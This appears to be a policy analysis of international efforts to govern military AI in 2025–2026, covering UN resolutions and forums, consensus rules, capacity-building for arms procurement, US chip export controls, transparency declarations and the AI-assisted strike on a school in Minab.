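Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command; China, India and Pakistan did not. The resolution's demand for human control applies to "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", in the wording reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

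In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States had already made a similar promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Mexico's demand is broader. For example, an early-warning centre might use software to separate missile launches from other heat sources in satellite images, and officers would then decide whether to alert the president. A person would still make the decision, but it is less clear whether people would control the whole system, because the software would have selected what the officers see. A government could therefore keep its own promise and still worry that others would accuse it of breaching the UN's demand.

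The wording also ties the demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear-armed states tend to resist when the Assembly presses them on it. These states may also refuse a "demand" from states without nuclear weapons on principle, even if they could accept its substance.

Some governments sympathetic to the text also had reservations. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland explains that it voted for the text but thought it neglected the specific problems of human control in nuclear systems and said too little about how the follow-up would work. It abstained on a preambular paragraph about malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, which in its view confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. Only 94 states voted for that paragraph in committee, compared with 115 for the whole text. Japan, which relies on American nuclear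 protection, abstained on the whole text and called for a better balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities. Switzerland and Japan both said that Mexico had improved the draft during consultations. Egypt thought the changes had made the text much less ambitious, and regretted that the nuclear-armed states "still elected to turn their back" after Mexico had tried to accommodate them.

Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* says that the votes against the resolution signal "grave danger". This seems too strong a reading of the votes alone, given what three of the states concerned promised in 2022. Egypt's complaint is harder to dismiss, because if sponsors weaken a text to win over the nuclear-armed states and most of those states oppose it anyway, the next sponsor has less reason to compromise.

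### From the 2025 report to the structured dialogue

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78) is a 151-page report that the Assembly requested in 2024. It summarises governments' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so no state has to endorse the summary. The report covers the opportunities and challenges that governments named, as well as proposed norms, existing initiatives and next steps, and ends with the Secretary-General's own observations and conclusions.

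The document therefore serves mainly as an inventory. It gave later meetings a common list to discuss and governments a reason to write down a position, which some may not have done before. Russia contributed substantially, although it had voted against requesting the document.

António Guterres, Secretary-General at the time, favoured rules that cover a system's whole life. A second UN report from 2025, on science and technology, calls this approach "critical" and describes it as finding points to intervene from design and development through deployment and use to decommissioning. According to the Arms Control Association, Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". South Korea had called the meeting, which was the Council's first high-level open debate on AI and security, and about 80 states and observers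 took part.

The three days of informal exchanges followed in June 2026. The Secretariat had budgeted for six three-hour sessions. Klare describes presentations by officials and academics on automated targeting and on decision-support systems, which recommend courses of action to commanders. One example was the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants warned that these tools speed up combat decisions and leave less time for judgment, which could lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths.

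The remedies on the table differed widely:

- a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems
- a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people
- exchanges of information between governments.

Participants did not agree on any of these. They did largely agree that more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do next. The meeting had no mandate to adopt anything, so the lack of agreement was not a major failure, but the sponsors went into the autumn without an agreed subject for further talks.

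Timing was also a problem. Just Security had pointed out in July that the First Committee would vote in October, before the parties to the CCW decided in November whether to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. Launching a large new process first might undercut the CCW, but the committee would lose a year if it waited.

The structured dialogue that the committee approved in October 2026 may have been an answer to this. Its name suggests a process more organised than the June exchanges but less ambitious than the working group many states had wanted, since working groups usually negotiate a report. Judging by *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, the sponsors also kept the word "responsible", despite objections from Mexico, Iran and Russia.

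Yes votes in committee rose from 163 in 2025 to 171, so at most 22 states opposed the text, abstained or missed the vote. The total does not show whether the United States or Russia changed its position, but the objections each raised over the previous year applied equally to the new text. The United States had objected to a UN path towards AI governance, which a dialogue continues. Russia had objected to the idea of responsible use and to a separate forum outside the Disarmament Commission.

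How much the dialogue can achieve depends on its rules. If delegations can only exchange views, it will resemble the June meeting but cover more topics. If they can adopt recommendations, they will need to decide whether a majority is enough to adopt one.

### The competing forums

Governments can already discuss military AI in several forums, which differ mainly in who may attend and how they reach a result.

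| Forum | Who takes part | Subject | How it decides | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | All military AI, with separate texts on autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Majority vote | Committee approved a structured dialogue in October |
| Disarmament Commission | All 193 UN members | Disarmament subjects that members agree to put on the agenda | Consensus | Met only informally this year |
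| CCW | 128 parties decide, others may attend | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Parties agreed in November to continue talks |
| REAIM summits | Governments, companies, researchers and others, but Russia received no invitation | All military AI | Each government chooses whether to endorse the summit document | Next summit in Nairobi, April 2027 |
| Political Declaration | Governments that endorse it | Military AI and autonomy | Voluntary endorsement | United States has suspended its efforts |

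The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Some observers expected the third to be the last, until Kenya announced during the Geneva exchanges that it would host a fourth. One advantage of the summits is that they include the companies that build the technology. The United States is less supportive of the summits than before but has not rejected them, whereas it does reject a UN role.

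The summits' obvious weakness is who gets invited. The organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the summits "destructive" and describes them as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. The exclusion may be justified, but when the First Committee takes up language from a summit, states that were not there have to vote on terms they did not help to write.

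The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 as a voluntary list of good practices that governments can endorse. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) credits the declaration and the REAIM summits with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons to the wider effects of AI, though neither is a universal process. Just Security reports that the declaration had considerable traction among like-minded states when the United States suspended its work on it. The suspension weakens the American suggestion that other countries should take up the subject outside the UN, because the declaration was the most developed option of that kind.

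The CCW has the narrowest subject and the longest history of talks. In early September 2026 its expert group, under a Dutch chair, reached consensus overnight on a document about autonomous weapons. The Netherlands welcomed this as a breakthrough, and The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) describes the document as a possible step toward global rules.

CNA calls the result of the November review conference "watered-down", but the parties did give experts two years to draw up a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), an article in The Science Diplomat. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. It kept the possibility of a non-binding result but not its timetable, so the consensus rule both helped and hindered the United States.

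Analysts disagree about whether so many forums help or hinder each other. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, argues that they can play complementary roles, with some setting technical standards and others negotiating politically, as long as governments coordinate them. Just Security is more concerned about confusion and fatigue. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, digital security and outer space. States of every size struggle to take part properly in all of them, and a foreign ministry with only one diplomat covering disarmament has to miss something else to attend each new forum.

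In October 2026, UNIDIR announced another forum, part of its new centre, to bring together people from every relevant sector to work on military AI. Geiss was vague about what it would do, but it could at least host useful conversations between governments and companies.

### Does a consensus rule bring the major powers in?

Just Security suggests that the United States and Russia might be more willing to join a UN process if every outcome required consensus, because each could block any result that crossed its red lines. The objection is that a state could use the same rule to block everything, including results that almost every other state wants.

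The first argument is fairly convincing in Russia's case, because Russia has named consensus as a condition. But its participation would not necessarily mean much. According to Just Security, Russia might take part only to keep the process from doing anything it dislikes.

The United States kept emerging technologies off the Disarmament Commission's agenda, even though the Commission works by consensus and the United States could have blocked any result. Yet it remains in the CCW, which also works by consensus, and it accepted the new UN mechanism on digital security. Consensus may therefore be necessary for American participation, but it is clearly not sufficient while the United States objects to the UN dealing with AI at all.

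Digital security is the best case for the supporters of consensus. A working group open to all UN members met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report unanimously. The First Committee then endorsed the report without a vote, on the same morning that it split over military AI. Belarus called it proof that countries could still find common ground, and Israel credited the consensus rule. The United States disowned several paragraphs, and Iran complained that the report left out threats that some states had raised, especially those involving private companies. But both accepted a permanent mechanism, which will also work by consensus.

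The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, is the best argument against a UN process on military AI. Its members produced the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing in the 1990s and have not finished one since. New Zealand told the First Committee in November 2025 that the cause was the Conference's working methods, "especially a strict consensus requirement even for procedural matters", and that some states abused the rule to keep observers out. Russia would dispute this, since it blames Western policy for the deadlock in disarmament. Both probably matter, because the consensus rule does not create disagreements but does let a single government stop all work over them.

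New Zealand's point about procedure points to a possible compromise. The General Assembly could create a working group on military AI by majority vote and let the group adopt its recommendations by consensus. No single state could then prevent the talks from opening, as the United States did at the Disarmament Commission. Russia could still block conclusions it disliked, but a majority in the Assembly could then renew the group's mandate or take up parts of the draft in a resolution. The majority would have to use that power sparingly, or the promise of consensus would soon mean little to the states it was meant to attract.

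Supporters could also go ahead without the United States. Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can join, even if some do not, and that a later US government could join. This approach is reasonable for developing general principles. It is less helpful for preventing an accident between two armed forces, because a majority of UN members cannot set up a hotline between governments that do not want one.

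Whether to require consensus should therefore depend on the purpose of the talks. States that want to ban some uses of AI have good reason to resist a consensus rule, since the countries they most want to restrain could block the text. The rule is less of a problem for states that mainly want confidence-building measures, because these work only between governments that have agreed to them.

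## What would international cooperation on military AI consist of?

The First Committee's texts on AI call for cooperation and capacity-building but don't specify who should teach what to whom. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) gives the fullest answer so far. Irma Argüello, founder and chair of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, which works on international security, first presented the ideas at the Geneva exchanges in June 2026.

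Argüello points out that most states will never build advanced military AI. They will buy or license it from a small number of companies and countries, often without fully understanding it. Even a government that distrusts its neighbour has reason to help, because it may be safer if the neighbour's officers know how their own software behaves and can recognise a malfunction.

Argüello proposes a "minimal international cooperation package", open to all states, with eight parts:

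1. a shared vocabulary
2. risk assessment over a system's whole life, from design to retirement
3. help with investigating suppliers and negotiating with them
4. legal and technical toolkits, such as model contract clauses and checklists
5. record-keeping that lets investigators reconstruct a failure
6. channels for telling other states about serious incidents
7. exercises in which officials rehearse failures
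8. secure updates and safe retirement of old systems.

"Minimal" is a fair description of the package, because no state would have to disclose sensitive capabilities or adopt the same policy as its neighbours. Argüello wants states to lead the work with help from outside experts, but names no host, budget or timetable, which is the package's main weakness.

### What states asked for

Governments had already asked for some of this in their submissions to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report. Chile wanted training programmes, workshops and seminars for diplomats, political officials and technical staff. El Salvador said that Latin American and Caribbean countries were behind developed ones in both technology and training, and needed national positions before they could participate properly in the talks. Indonesia made one of the longest lists of requests, including technical training, joint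 research and technology transfer. It pointed out that developing countries often lack both AI and the means to govern it.

Japan and Norway, both potential donors, committed to more cooperation on capacity-building. Japan wanted to narrow the "knowledge gap" about responsible use, mainly by exchanging good practices and lessons learned. Neither commitment came with a programme or funding.

A little of this cooperation already happens. In June 2024 Chile and Costa Rica organised a regional workshop on military AI that brought together 12 Latin American and Caribbean states, with sponsorship from the Netherlands and South Korea. Austria and Germany ran an exchange of oversight practices under the American-led Political Declaration. The American decision to suspend work on the declaration is a good reason not to let such exchanges depend on one government.

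The submissions use "capacity-building" for two different things. Japan offered to share knowledge, while Egypt also wanted technology transfer and a guarantee that developing countries could benefit from military applications of AI. The Secretary-General's summary lists knowledge-sharing and technology transfer together, although technology transfer is much riskier for the giver. A course on the law of targeting takes up a few people's time, but a trained targeting model could end up with the giver's enemies.

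### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a country with no AI industry wants software to help its army choose targets. A foreign company offers a system that compares drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio signals, then gives officers a ranked list of possible targets. An officer decides whether to attack. The company says the system is 95 per cent accurate and keeps a human in control. The defence ministry has one procurement lawyer, a few engineers and six weeks to reply.

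The ministry's first problem is that key terms can mean different things. "Human in control" could describe an officer who spends an hour checking each target or one who has twenty seconds to press a button. Indonesia complained in its submission that states have not agreed what "meaningful" human control means in practice, and Israel said that even "artificial intelligence" is open to a range of interpretations. "Accurate" can also mislead. If 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in a day's footage are military, software that labelled every vehicle civilian would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss all the military ones.

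Researchers and government experts could write a shared glossary that separates these meanings. The ministry could then ask the company how many of the 50 military vehicles its software finds, how many civilian ones it wrongly lists, and how much time an officer typically has to review each recommendation.

The lawyer needs help with weapons reviews. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, parties must check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful before they use it. Military lawyers from a state that does this regularly could take the ministry's staff through an old review and then comment on the staff's own first review. France said in its submission that states must repeat the review when new components may significantly change a weapon's effects. With that training, the lawyer would know to ask which software updates change how the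 system ranks targets, and whether the company will announce them early enough for a new review.

The engineers' main concern is how the company got the 95 per cent figure. Pakistan warned in its submission that AI tested in one environment may not work reliably in a more complicated one. If the company tested its software in open desert and the buyer's border runs through forest and villages, the figure is weak evidence of how well the software will work there.

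An army buying a targeting system could learn from another army's test engineers how they choose difficult cases, such as a tractor under camouflage netting, and how many images they need before they trust a result. The buyer could then ask where the system's training images came from and insist on a trial with its own footage before paying. The other army will probably share its methods more readily than its results, because a list of the cases that confuse a targeting system would also help an enemy fool it.

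Contracts are where a small buyer may gain most. Argüello says that a state should be able to answer five questions before it signs:

- Who controls updates and remote access?
- Which foreign laws and government orders bind the supplier?
- Can the state audit, test and explain the system?
- Who reports, investigates and stops the system after an incident?
- Can the state leave the contract without losing an ability it needs?

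Procurement lawyers from several states could turn these questions into a single set of model clauses for each ministry to adapt. One clause might forbid the company to change or suspend the system without written permission, and another might require it to hand over its logs after an accident. A single small customer has little bargaining power, but a company that sees the same clause in ten tenders has more reason to accept it. Richer states have similar worries. Norway's submission, for example, mentions dependence on outside providers and loss of control over updates.

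A table-top exercise tests whether the clauses would work. Officials from the defence and foreign ministries meet with officers and, ideally, someone from the company, while a facilitator from another country or a UN body reads out events in stages. For example, after an overnight update the software starts listing school buses as troop carriers, and an officer has already approved one strike. The participants have to decide who switches the system off, who preserves the records and who warns the neighbouring state. They may discover that nobody has the company's emergency number, or that only the company can restore the previous version of the software. It is much better to raise these problems before signing. Argüello also wants governments to use such exercises to decide which uses of AI they would refuse altogether.

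Buyers can easily forget to plan for a system's retirement. When the army replaces the system, its staff should delete the data, cancel passwords and other credentials, disable remote access, dispose of the hardware and keep a record of each step. Specialists who have retired similar systems could supply the checklist. The ministry could ask whether the company will keep copies of its drone footage and target lists, and whether the company may use them to train a product it later sells to a neighboring country. The ministry should also ask for its data in a form that another supplier's software can read.

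This help gives the ministry a reason to refuse the contract if the company's answers are bad, though it doesn't oblige the company to give good ones. That reason is useful only if the government is prepared to do without the system. Campaigners who want to keep AI out of targeting could also object that training and model clauses make such purchases look respectable. They have a point, but many governments will buy these systems anyway, and civilians are in more danger when the buyer never asked about accuracy or updates.

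### UNIDIR's centre and its framework for companies

The Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched on the last day of the Geneva exchanges, is the most obvious host for this work. All five major nuclear powers fund it, which gives it an unusually broad base, since those governments agree on little else about military AI. Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted a briefing with UNIDIR before the launch (UNIDIR, 2026).

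UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) promises a lexicon of AI security terms and guidance for national AI and defence strategies. The centre's page adds training, toolkits and lower barriers to participation for developing economies. UNIDIR already has related projects, including an online portal of AI policies, draft guidelines for writing a national strategy on AI in security and defence, research on decommissioning, and a yearly fellowship in Geneva for women diplomats (UNIDIR, 2026).

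Most of these projects serve people who write policy or negotiate at the UN. The ministry in the example also needs people who can read a test report and a contract. UNIDIR's planned guidelines for companies come closest to meeting that need. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes voluntary principles and practical guidance, which the institute is writing with the UN human rights office. UNIDIR hopes to give companies a common baseline and to show governments what responsible procurement looks like.

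UNIDIR says it launched the framework at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, but drafting seems to have only started then. In October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the institute was still developing the framework and would consult defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week, ABC News reported.

The framework's named contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others chose to stay off the public list, and no contributor has to endorse the result or follow it. A company can therefore help write the guidelines, keep its role private and then ignore them. This is a serious weakness if governments hope that the framework alone will restrain the industry. But if a ministry copies a guideline into a contract, the seller has to comply with it. The framework would be most useful to governments as a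 source of contract terms, especially to those with very few procurement lawyers.

### Who may have the technology?

In their submissions, some states also addressed access to the technology, which training and model clauses do not determine. Egypt opposed "discriminatory export controls" and Pakistan wanted non-discriminatory access to peaceful uses of AI. India said that any regulation should cover applications and use, not the technology or its components. Chile wanted to keep harmful military AI from irresponsible actors without reducing fair access to civilian AI.

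Chile's position is sensible but hard to carry out, because the same chips can train both the crop sorter and the vehicle finder. Suppliers risk strengthening a rival's army if they sell the chips for farming, or holding back a poor country's harvests if they refuse. The Secretary-General's report notes that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI, so suppliers largely make these decisions alone or with their allies.

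The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell such chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the buyer's office is in another country. But a Chinese company can still use the chips without buying them, by renting access to them over the internet from a data centre in a third country.

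A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted this kind of rental since 19 November 2026. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

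"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The official case for the rule is that companies could otherwise use remote computing in third countries to get around the older limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). A more general argument for controlling computing power is that a supplier can count chips and refuse to deliver them, but can't recall a trained model or make sure that its owner uses it only for civilian purposes. The United States therefore has more power to slow the Chinese army's progress in AI before a model is trained than after.

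The main objection is that the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how the customer uses the computing power, so the licence requirement covers a crop model as well as a targeting model. This is almost the opposite of what India asked for. It also supports China's complaint that the controls hold back its civilian economy. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term American aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power for "military and civilian purposes".

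The United States has also tried to separate military and civilian uses. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China required exporters to confirm that the chips would not go to restricted military users and to show that the total computing power they sent would not exceed half of what American customers had received. The rule's text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, also requires the buyer to screen its remote customers and an independent laboratory to check every shipment.

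These conditions are fairer to a company that really works on crops. They are much harder to enforce, though, because a laboratory can confirm how powerful a chip is but not what its owner will train on it next year. A rule based on where a company is headquartered is easier to apply, but it also covers a lot of harmless work.

Other countries also bear some of the burden. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, so an exporter needs a licence to sell the chips to a university in Jakarta but not to a qualifying American company in the same city. In 2025 Indonesia had asked the UN for governance without "conditionalities or barriers that restrict equitable access". It might understandably call the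 rule discriminatory, although a licence requirement is not a ban and the risk of diversion may be real.

Controls like these could also affect the imaginary ministry. Suppose it runs the targeting software in a national data centre, which covers its costs by renting spare capacity to a Chinese online retailer. If the rental passes the threshold, the centre will need a US licence for its next order of American chips, even though the retailer has nothing to do with the army. A model clause could require the software company to warn the ministry about such risks but could not remove them.

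The next change may also be hard to predict. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen that happen before. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

To address the dispute over access, Argüello proposes that states first learn to evaluate, supervise and buy AI systems responsibly, and only then get help with sensitive military capabilities. Work could start now, because suppliers have little reason to withhold a glossary or a course for lawyers. But Egypt might reasonably suspect that suppliers will provide the courses and then withhold the technology.

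A supplier could reduce that suspicion by promising easier licences to states that can show they keep track of their chips and screen their customers. This might work for Indonesia or Malaysia, where the United States says it is concerned about diversion. It would do little for China, because the United States is worried about how capable China's forces might become, and better record-keeping would not ease that worry.

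## What could states disclose about their military AI?

The First Committee has not asked armies in any of its texts to publish how they use AI, so each government decides what to reveal. It could publish roughly eight things, of which a national strategy reveals the least and the systems themselves reveal the most. The order of the others is approximate, because a frank report on one accident can reveal more than a vague summary of a hundred tests.

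### Strategies, policies and procedures

National strategies, in which governments set out what they want from AI, are probably the most common disclosure. For example, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. Other states could learn from this that the Pentagon meant to use AI widely, but not which systems worked or what officers would let those systems do in the war with Iran that began the following month.

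A defence ministry's policy on human control sets out which decisions it reserves for people. The American directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In August 2025 eleven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, gave the CCW's expert group a joint paper on the "human element". Bruun and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. A neighbouring state can learn from such papers what commanders should do, but not how long officers actually spend on each target.

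A government can also describe how its lawyers review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol. Britain published a description in 2016 and Australia in 2018, and France told the UN in 2025 when it thinks states must repeat a review. (The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require similar reviews.) From such a description, other states would learn who carries out the review, at what stage, and whether the lawyers can stop a purchase. They would not learn whether a particular weapon passed, because Article 36 requires states to carry out reviews but not to publish them. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. If a government decides it doesn't, its targeting software may never go through a review.

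States could publish the standards they use to test military AI. Britain's defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI in November 2024 that covers testing among other topics. Detailed standards would show other states which conditions an army considers before using a system, such as snow, jamming or camouflage. They would not show whether a particular system had passed its tests, or whether anyone had waived a test to meet a deadline.

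### What armies do in practice

Governments say little about the tasks they give to AI. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that a "variety of advanced AI tools" was helping leaders make faster decisions. Many armies could say the same, so it would be more useful to list tasks separately, such as sorting drone video, ranking targets, choosing weapons and estimating civilian deaths, because a mistake has different consequences in each. Most American agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but the requirement exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A rival could use a list of military tasks to work out where software influences an attack, but not how well the software performs or how far officers rely on it.

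No government appears to publish regular reports on incidents involving its military AI. The public usually learns about these incidents from journalists. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions an American special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. China would have had good reason to want an official account of that error. An incident report can show how a failure happened and what the army changed afterwards. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because an army that reports very few incidents may be careful or may not be looking for them.

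Test results are more sensitive still. Maven, the American targeting system, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Publishing such results is a risk because an enemy would learn when to move its vehicles. It could conclude little about Maven today, because the figures are more than two years old and developers will have changed the software since. The figures also don't show how well analysts and software perform together.

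Finally, a government could hand over the system itself, including the trained model, the code and the records of past use, so that foreign engineers could run their own tests. They wouldn't learn how officers behave under pressure or what the next update would change. No government gives a rival this kind of access, and even paying customers may have trouble getting it.

### A sample declaration

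Suppose one of the two neighbours with patrol drones on their shared border, here called Lorvia, decides to publish one page about its military AI.

> **Declaration of the Republic of Lorvia on its military uses of AI**
>
> 1. Lorvia is committed to the responsible, ethical and trustworthy use of AI.
> 2. Lorvia complies with international law, including international humanitarian law.
> 3. Lorvia has no lethal autonomous weapons.
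> 4. Humans remain in control of all decisions to use force.
> 5. Our border force has 40 unarmed patrol drones that plan their own routes. A drone that loses contact with its operator for more than 60 seconds returns to base.
> 6. Our army uses software that ranks possible targets. The software cannot launch a weapon. Before each attack, an officer must compare the target with an image taken in the past 30 days and record the result.
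> 7. Military lawyers review all new weapons and all targeting software. They repeat the review after any update that changes how the software ranks targets.
> 8. We test targeting software in forest, in snow and under jamming. It has proved highly accurate.
> 9. If our AI contributes to a civilian death or an accidental border crossing, we will publish a report within 90 days. We published two such reports last year.
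> 10. We may withhold any information for reasons of national security.

The neighbour learns nothing from the first line, because no government would announce the opposite. The second restates a duty that Lorvia already has. It is slightly informative, since Iran has questioned whether humanitarian law fully applies to AI, but the neighbour still can't tell what Lorvia's army does differently as a result.

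Line 3, which sounds like the strongest promise on the page, depends on a definition that states have not agreed on. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the CCW's description to say that the weapons identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting already included identifying, and that a separate requirement could make the category too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which other states feared would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Lorvia could therefore own a drone that finds and destroys unmanned radar stations by itself and still believe that line 3 is true.

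A neighbour also can't tell from line 4 whether Lorvia's officers have learned to treat human control as a legal requirement or as guidance. In 2025 most states in the CCW group endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan thought existing law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply with the law.

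Line 5 is much better. The neighbour's border guards now know that a drone drifting across at night is probably lost and unarmed, so they have a reason to wait before shooting it down. They can also check Lorvia's declaration, because if they recover a drone with a missile under its wing, they will know it was false. Line 9 can be checked too, because anyone can count 90 days after a known accident.

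Lines 6 and 7 would reassure a neighbour that already trusts Lorvia a little. They describe specific duties, but outsiders can't watch the officer compare the images or the lawyers do their review. The first half of line 8 is informative, but the second half means nothing without a number and an explanation of what the test measured.

Line 10 could cancel most of the others. As written, if Lorvia publishes no report, that could mean either that nothing happened or that Lorvia is using line 10. Lorvia does need some exception for secrets, but it could promise to announce each time it withholds a report and to show the full version to a parliamentary committee.

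### Rivals, citizens and the people harmed

The neighbouring army cares most about line 5 because it wants to predict what Lorvia's machines will do. It has little need for the names of people killed in an accident, and it will suspect deception in every sentence.

Lorvia's own parliament and voters want to know whether the government follows its rules and whether the software was worth the money, so line 6, the contract and the test results matter more to them. Unlike a foreign government, members of parliament can examine secret material in closed sessions. They can then keep the results secret but still tell the public whether the army met its own standards.

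Nearly all of the declaration is useless to the family of somebody killed by mistake. They need to know what happened on a particular day, who was responsible and whether they can claim compensation. A general policy or a closed hearing in the capital doesn't help them. They need the report promised in line 9, in a language they can read, even if it contains little of interest to the neighbouring army.

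These differences matter because much of the discussion at the UN is between governments, which can easily design disclosures for rival states and forget everyone else.

### The human rights case against secrecy

Campaigners argued for the other two groups at the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris (of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19) and Siatitsa and Falchetta (both of Privacy International) object that delegations treated military AI as a separate subject, although it often relies on the same models, data and companies as civilian AI. They argue that states have widely accepted transparency and oversight as principles for AI in general and should build on them for military AI.

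Joris and colleagues are most concerned about data. Military systems often rely on fingerprints or other biometric records, facial recognition, and patterns of movement and communication from mass surveillance. They argue that collecting this data already affects people's privacy, whether or not an army ever uses the finished system in a war, while delegates in Geneva largely treated the data as a neutral technical input. If an army registers everyone in a district and later uses the register to build target lists, most of those people will never learn that they were in it, so they can't challenge an error.

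Exemptions for national security make it harder to find out about states' military AI. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* points out, for example, that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence and national security. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* asks states to stop using "national security" as a blanket justification and to show that each system is lawful, necessary, proportionate and under independent oversight. It also calls on governments to disclose how they use military AI and what they do to reduce the risks to human rights.

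The United States and Israel, two of the most prominent military users of AI, did not actively take part in the exchanges, so the campaigners did not get a full reply there. Governments have made most of their counterarguments elsewhere. India, Russia and the United States object to applying human rights law to military AI. Armies add that an enemy could use a description of their data and methods to hide from them. They also argue that AI can make attacks more accurate, so delaying it might lead to more deaths.

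The reply is persuasive for some information, such as the signs an army uses to recognise an enemy commander, which it can't publish during a war. But it is much weaker for the legal basis for collecting biometric data, the kinds of data in a system or the name of the supplier. Governments settle these matters during research and procurement, often in peacetime, when it is harder to argue that only the law of armed conflict applies.

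The claim about accuracy also needs evidence that armies rarely publish. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased when the military introduced the system, although that alone doesn't prove that Maven was the cause. The Pentagon could respond by publishing its own figures.

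The campaigners' case has weaknesses too. Joris and colleagues cite a 2024 General Assembly resolution that calls on states not to use AI that can't comply with human rights law. But the resolution covers only non-military AI, so it reflects the separation they dislike and does little to help overcome it. Privacy International also wants a moratorium, until new rules exist, on AI in decisions to use force, including systems that only give advice. A government could reasonably accept the case for transparency but reject the moratorium.

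### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The physical evidence also points to the United States. Just Security notes that images of missile fragments were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that no other country in the war is known to operate them. (The UN mission counted two missiles, while Just Security describes three strikes.)

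The causes are less certain, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Yet satellite images suggest that builders had walled it off by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

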